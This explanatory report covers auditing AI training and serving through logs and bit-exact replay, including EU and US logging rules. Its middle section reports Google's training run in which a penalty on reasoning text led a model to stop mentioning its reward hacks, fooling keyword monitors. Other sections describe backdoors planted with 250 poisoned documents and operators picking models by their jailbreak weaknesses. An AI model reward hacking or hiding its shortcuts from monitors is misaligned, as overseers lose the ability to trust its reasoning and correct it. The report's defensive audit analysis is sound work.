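These odds assume that the auditor picks each step separately. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, replaying ten whole stretches of 100 steps takes less computation. That works about as well if the altered steps are scattered at random. If they are consecutive, they fall within three or four stretches out of 850, and the chance of detection drops to about 4 percent.

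### Documents in the declared dataset

If the 250 documents are in the declared dataset, the auditor could replay all 85,000 steps and find no mismatch, because the operator did exactly what the log describes.

The operator may not know that the documents are there. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders add to public web pages would survive crawling, text extraction and the filters used for a recent open dataset. About 0.13 percent of attempts would succeed, but the number of pages is very large. Removing duplicates made no difference. Having a model rewrite the text, as some operators do, removed the less natural kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

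Donaghy and colleagues say an audit of Open-1B can detect a backdoor planted with undisclosed data but doesn't remove biases from the model. They also say the audit lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That claim is too strong, because the auditor can be certain which documents the model was trained on but still has to work out what it learned from them.

An auditor would be unlikely to find the poisoned documents by reading the data at random. Open-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be one in 1.3 million. Someone who read 10,000 documents would have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing one. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce 332,000 false alarms. Hu and colleagues also warn that poisoned documents can look like ordinary text, which makes them hard for a filter to detect.

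The search is much easier once somebody has seen the model misbehave. If investigators know the trigger, they can search the dataset for it. If they know only the behaviour, they can try to trace it back to the examples that caused it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports doing this for a general loss of safety in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training on data filtered this way made attacks less successful and left the models' abilities about the same. Finding 250 documents behind a rare trigger would be harder, because without the trigger there is no bad behaviour to trace.

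Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker chooses the documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The defender has this advantage only if the operator kept the data. A committed dataset also prevents the operator from quietly deleting the documents after someone discovers the backdoor.

### Recording where the data came from

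To investigate a suspicious document, the auditor needs to know how it got into the dataset. An audit log must record both the data's provenance (its origin) and its lineage (the changes made to it since), a distinction the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) makes.

| What the operator records | What an investigator can ask |
|---|---|
| A hash of each source file, with the place and date of download | Is this the file its publisher released, or did someone alter it? |
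| Each filter's version and threshold, who chose them, and what the filter removed | Why did this document get in, and what did the operator leave out? |
| Groups of duplicates and the copies kept | How many times did the model read this text? |
| For synthetic text, the exact model that wrote it, with the prompt, settings and seed | Where did this claim come from, and could the other model have passed on a fault? |
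| The author and licence | Was the operator allowed to use this, and what has to go if the author withdraws permission? |
| Each document's place in the training sequence | Which steps used this document, and what else did the model read in those steps? |

The last record takes some care because training programs join documents end to end and cut the result into windows of equal length. Suppose documents A, B and C have 1,500, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, and a window holds 4,097. The first window contains all of A and the first 2,597 tokens of B. The second starts with the remaining 403 tokens of B and continues with C. If the log lists the documents in order with their lengths, an investigator can add up the lengths to find which documents are in a window or which windows contain a document. The batch schedule then gives the training step. With Open-1B, an auditor can recompute the document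 order from the seed and the file lists.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool that keeps such records, including authors and licences. On 219,555 Wikipedia pages, it slowed data processing by 1.3 to 4 percent with one common toolkit and by 2.1 to 19 percent with another. Without records for each piece of text, an operator removing one author's work might have to delete up to 101 times too much, compared with an excess of about 30 percent with them. The tool links the final text directly to its source and skips the stages in between, so an auditor can't use it to answer the questions about filters. It also doesn't infer links that nobody recorded at the time.

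Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 100 bytes per document, records for Open-1B's whole dataset would take about 33 GB, roughly the size of two of its checkpoints.

In practice the records are often incomplete. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the provenance of most large training datasets as thinly documented. One of its examples is the Pile, a public dataset that included a collection of books from a pirate library. The records for synthetic text can be just as incomplete. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report on a model for industrial purchasing, names the model that rewrote some of the training text. But it lists the rewriting model's exact revision and a hash of the prompt as unavailable, so an auditor couldn't regenerate that text to check it.

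Even Open-1B's record has gaps. Donaghy and colleagues built the dataset from four public collections that others had already filtered, and applied only three simple filters of their own. An auditor can trace a passage to one of these collections but has to rely on its publisher for anything earlier. The two web collections also overlap, and the team didn't remove near-duplicates. A poisoned document that appears in both may therefore count twice, and the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data.

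An operator could also invent a document's origin, so the auditor needs a copy from an independent source to confirm it, as with an agent's saved web pages.

### Testing checkpoints for declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a check that doesn't depend on exact replay. They defined a proof-of-training-data as any protocol for proving which data produced a model. In their protocol, the operator hands over the training data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had outlined a similar record for enforcing rules on large training runs.

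The main test looks for recent memories. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Suppose the loss on unseen text stays at 3.0. If the loss on a passage falls from 3.0 at one checkpoint to 2.8 at the next, M rises from 0 to 0.2, and the operator probably trained on the passage in between. If most passages declared for that interval show no such rise, the operator probably made up the checkpoint or used other data.

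The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the operator skipped. By definition, 10 percent of unseen passages fall in the lowest tenth of changes in M for unseen text. Suppose only 1 percent of passages fall that low when the operator really trained on them. If the operator skipped half of the declared passages, the share would be

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

Dividing this by 10 percent gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the share skipped. On a 124-million-parameter model, checking 1 percent of the passages was enough to distinguish honest intervals from ones with fairly small omissions. The new tests used about 1.3 percent as much compute as the training run.

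This test misses undeclared documents because the auditor doesn't have them and so can't measure how well the model remembers them. Choi and colleagues could detect larger additions in other ways. When they added 5 percent computer code to one training interval, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining the interval gave a clearly different result. But their retraining allows for small hardware differences, and a few documents may change the weights by less than that allowance. They acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

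Bit-exact replay removes the allowance, so a single undeclared document is enough to cause a mismatch in the step that used it. The memory test is still useful alongside replay because it takes little enough compute to run on every interval. For example, it can expose a log that joins two different runs, because the model won't have memorized the data from before the join. Neither method helps if the poisoned documents are in the declared data, since the model memorizes them like any others.

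### Questions about the rest of the model's history

The same reasoning applies to other things an auditor might want to know about a model.

Replay can settle whether the operator continued training after the last logged step. The auditor hashes the released weights and compares the result with the last hash in the log, since even one more step would change the hash. Most models go through several stages after pre-training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and conversion to a shorter number format, so each stage needs its own log that starts from the hash where the previous one ended. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signing the operator's claims about data, code and settings together with a hash of the finished model, so that nobody can attach the claims to a different model. If the operator keeps the weights on its own servers, the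 auditor also has to replay some of the model's answers to check that the servers use the logged version.

A starting checkpoint of unknown origin is a bigger problem, because replay verifies only what happened after it. In an example from *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the developer has already trained the starting model on a private dataset. Choi and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which an operator declares the finished model to be the starting point. In Hu and colleagues' results, a backdoor remained after later training that was entirely clean, so a log of only that later training would have replayed perfectly despite the backdoor. The auditor also needs the log of the earlier run and, if none exists, can only test the model's behaviour.

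Replay can't show whether the operator chose the model from many attempts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained by the same recipe with different seeds are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An operator could train 20 versions, choose the one whose weaknesses it prefers, and publish only that version's log. The log would be accurate, and the replay would match it at every step.

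Choi and colleagues limit this freedom by calculating the seed from hashes of all the training data. The seed determines the starting weights and the data order, so changing a single bit of the data changes both. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that would produce the same model. But to allow honest experiments with several seeds, the operator also chooses a 32-bit number that goes into the calculation, which leaves about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. A public random number drawn after the operator has committed to the data would be better. Even then, the operator could abandon a run and start again with a new draw, so the auditor would have to account for the computing used by unpublished runs.

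Replay is least able to establish the intent behind a reward. If an operator's reinforcement learning gives higher scores to short answers, replay can confirm the scores and the resulting updates. The auditor could also change the reward, rerun part of the training and compare the resulting models, which would help show what the reward does. Neither method would reveal whether the operator wanted to save money, please users or discourage the model from explaining itself. To find out, an investigator needs earlier versions of the reward, the discussions about changing it and interviews with the people who made the decision.

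## Incidents at Anthropic and Google, and the logs the law requires

Operators also make honest mistakes, and some publish how they tracked them down. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults that had lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Neither company reported what a bit-exact record would have added to its investigation, so any claim about that is an inference from these accounts.

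### Three overlapping faults

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. McAllister writes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) that Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and didn't begin investigating until late August.

The earliest fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts the share at 16 percent in the worst hour. After one request reached the wrong server, the rest of the conversation usually went there too, so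 some people got repeated bad answers while most noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

The other two faults began around 25 August on servers that use TPUs, Google's own AI chips. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

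The last fault involved numerical precision and the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, even at temperature zero, and added a workaround. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler moved some of the operations to 32 bits because the chip handles that format natively. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could then identify different ones. For example, token probabilities of 0.3014 and 0.3001 are distinct in 32 bits, but both round to 0.3008 in BF16, so an operation that has to break the tie may select the less probable token.

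In late August, engineers rewrote this code to solve the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a different bug. To save time, the server used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and with certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong tokens. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A short program that triggered the bug on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors.

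Anthropic took several attempts to identify the models this bug had affected. On 9 September, it announced a second fault affecting Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). Three days later, it added Claude Opus 3 to the list on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). Engineers never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

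McAllister gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Anthropic's benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other, and engineers had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular software changes. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported as feedback, which were often the ones they needed to reproduce a fault.

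### Replaying a faulty answer

Replaying the affected requests under the original conditions would probably have revealed nothing. The servers were running the wrong configuration or a badly compiled program, and the same configuration and program should produce the same bad answer. To find the cause, engineers would have had to change something and run the request again.

A configuration log would have been enough to reveal the routing fault if it recorded which kind of server handled each request. A simple count would then have shown short requests going to the million-token servers. Replay would have helped only if the log was wrong, for instance if it listed the server that should have handled a request instead of the one that did. Replaying the request on the listed server would then have produced different bits. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, about 370 random replays would have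 had a 95 percent chance of including at least one misrouted request, and 18 would have been enough in the worst hour. The replayed requests would have to come from separate conversations, because misrouted requests clustered within conversations.

Detecting the stray Thai and Chinese characters wouldn't have required a bit-exact match either. A tolerant check like that of Karvonen and colleagues, which measures how far the chosen token scores below the top-scoring one, would have flagged them, since rounding can't explain a token that makes no sense.

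A bit-exact record would have been most useful for the compiler bug, which engineers had trouble reproducing. The record would have contained the conditions that triggered the bug, including the batch size and the exact compiled program. Engineers could have rerun a failing request without debugging tools to check that it failed every time, then rerun it with the exact method instead of the approximate one. Anthropic could have done this on its own servers, but an outside auditor would have needed access to TPUs because the published emulators imitate only NVIDIA and AMD chips.

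An archive of software versions would also have helped engineers trace complaints to software changes. Suppose Anthropic made eight changes to its serving software in August, and a logged request gives a bad answer with the newest version and a good one with the oldest. Engineers can identify the change in three reruns by halving the range each time, as in the search for a disputed training step. If two faults affect the same request, they have to repeat the search after fixing one of them. They also have to use the logged random seed, because otherwise a better answer might be due to luck. But even with the seed, a harmless rounding change can alter the text, so someone has to judge whether the answer is worse.

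Replay could also have given a clearer answer about Sonnet 4. Engineers could have rerun 3,000 random Sonnet 4 requests from the period and compared the server's candidate tokens with those from the exact method. If they had found no errors, they could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that the bug affected at most about 0.1 percent of requests.

Replay would have given outsiders a way to check whether Anthropic was secretly serving a worse model at busy times, as some users suspected. McAllister denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but users had to take its word for it. If Anthropic had committed to its logs at the time, an auditor could have replayed requests from busy and quiet hours with the declared weights. Outputs from a worse model would not have matched. Here too, a tolerant check would have caught most substitutions.

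### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's incident happened in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, it might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. Developers worry that penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning will teach it to stop mentioning them.

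Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use an accident of this kind to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning text in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

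If the 26 percent rise is a fair measure of how much hacking increased, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled:

1.26 × 36.4% / 11.2% ≈ 4.1

By the same estimate, the number of hacks the model did mention fell by only about 10 percent. Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

Google obtained these figures by analysing an existing run. It compared that run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In the second run, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the first run, though a single pair of runs can differ by chance.

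A bit-exact replay of the faulty run would have matched at every step, because the trainer correctly applied the scores it received. The useful record is an ordinary log of the text the grader saw, because any reasoning in that text would reveal the fault.

Google could have used the logged answers and scores to find the first affected step. Engineers could have scored every saved answer again with the reasoning removed, then looked for the first score that differed from the logged one. This would have required rerunning only the grader, not the model. For example, suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will copy the expected output into its program, and the program then passes all the tests. A grader that can read the reasoning might give the answer 0.2, while one that can't might give it 1.

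Google could then have restored the training state from just before that step and continued without the penalty. In a deterministic system, the new run starts out bit-identical to the old one, so only the penalty can explain the first difference between them. Exactness helps much less after that, because the two runs soon have little in common. To measure how the penalty affects later behaviour, Google would have needed several runs with it and several without, each with a different seed. This is feasible for a small experiment, and it works almost as well without bit-exact replay.

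Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, on a benchmark created after the model was released. Outsiders can't tell whether pressure on its reasoning during training contributed to this, but Google could check whether there was any such pressure if it kept a record of what its graders saw.

### European rules on event logs

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, or monitoring its use. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include the start and end of each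 use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

Article 19, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

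Under the same regulation, the Commission's AI Office can order operators to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, which could matter more for an investigation. This power covers the AI systems the office supervises directly, including those built into very large online platforms. The office can also demand access to these systems, appoint outside auditors and fine operators for misleading answers. But an order to keep data can't recover a random seed or batch size that nobody recorded.

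Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so these duties still apply. Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act require developers to document, among other things, the model's architecture and size, the training methods and main design choices, where the data came from and how they selected it, and the computing and energy used. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents. The required documentation describes a training run too generally for anyone to repeat even one step from it.

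| What a replay needs | What the EU rules ask for |
|---|---|
| The exact weights of each version | A description of the architecture and the number of parameters |
| The training data in order | The type and origin of the data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it |
| Checkpoints, random-number state and a hash for each step | Nothing comparable |
| Hardware, software versions and division of work | Total computing used and training time |
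| The full prompt, tool results and answer | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; for biometric identification, the inputs that led to a match |
| Seeds, sampling settings and batch sizes | Nothing specific |
| A commitment that fixes the log at the time | Nothing comparable |

The law also covers what people did with the output, which replay doesn't capture. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that even detailed technical logs are not enough for this. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for a decision or whether anyone really checked it. A bit-exact replay of a hiring system would reproduce its ranking of the candidates but wouldn't show whether the recruiter considered anyone below the top candidate.

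Neither incident fits these rules well. Google's experiment wasn't part of a product, so the documentation duties for released models probably wouldn't cover it. Most requests to Claude don't involve a high-risk use, and even when one does, the record may be split between two companies. Suppose a firm builds a system for sorting job applications and sends each application to a model run by another company. The firm can log the application, the answer, the time and the model's name, but only the other company knows which server handled the request and in what batch. In August 2025, such a firm's log would have shown the answers getting worse while the model's name stayed the same.

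### California and New York

American state laws require less technical detail. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. A drop in answer quality wouldn't count. Under the law's main retention rule, developers may redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages from the documents they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

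The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring an audit record. Developers would have had to keep details of their safety tests for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The details had to be sufficient for others to repeat the testing procedure, though not necessarily to reproduce the results bit for bit. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so this duty may not have survived in its original form. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

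### How long to keep users' text

A replayable log of a deployed model contains everything users wrote, so each extra month of storage adds to the harm a leak or misuse could do. The European rules set a minimum storage period of six months, but data protection law takes precedence. Flux Point Studios, which sells compliance software, recommends a cautious reading in which operators log only what the purposes in Article 12 require and replace names with codes where possible. An operator who followed this advice would probably leave out much of the data needed for a replay.

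An operator could keep software versions, batch sizes, seeds and request lengths for years, since they reveal little about a user. The text of users' conversations needs to be kept only as long as it usually takes to notice a problem. Anthropic's faults lasted between about one and six weeks from introduction to the end of the fixes, so two months of text would have covered them. Operators would have to keep text much longer to cover a backdoor that nobody triggers for a year, but they can look for one in the training record instead.

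Deleting one person's text usually wouldn't prevent a replay of someone else's request. The content of the other requests in a batch rarely affects the bits, so an auditor can replace the deleted text with meaningless text of the same length. The exception is the 8-bit format that uses one scale for the whole batch. When a user asks for deletion, an operator using that format would have to either keep the whole batch or give up exact replay.

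Engineers could also find many faults without reading any conversations. An operator can mix its own test prompts with ordinary traffic on the production servers and replay only the test prompts. These contain nothing private, and they pass through the same routing, compiler and batches as users' requests. As one of its remedies, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and bit-for-bit comparison would be a natural addition. Test prompts will still miss faults that depend on unusual inputs. To find those, a protected program could replay users' requests and report only the server, the software version and the operation where the results first differed.

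If the operator deletes the text of a conversation but keeps the commitment to it, a customer who saved the conversation can still bring a complaint. The customer gives the saved text to the auditor, who hashes it together with the secret random number from the operator's log and compares the result with the commitment. If they match, this is the text the server processed, and the auditor can replay the request. The operator has to commit to any hidden instructions separately and keep a copy of them, because the customer never saw them.
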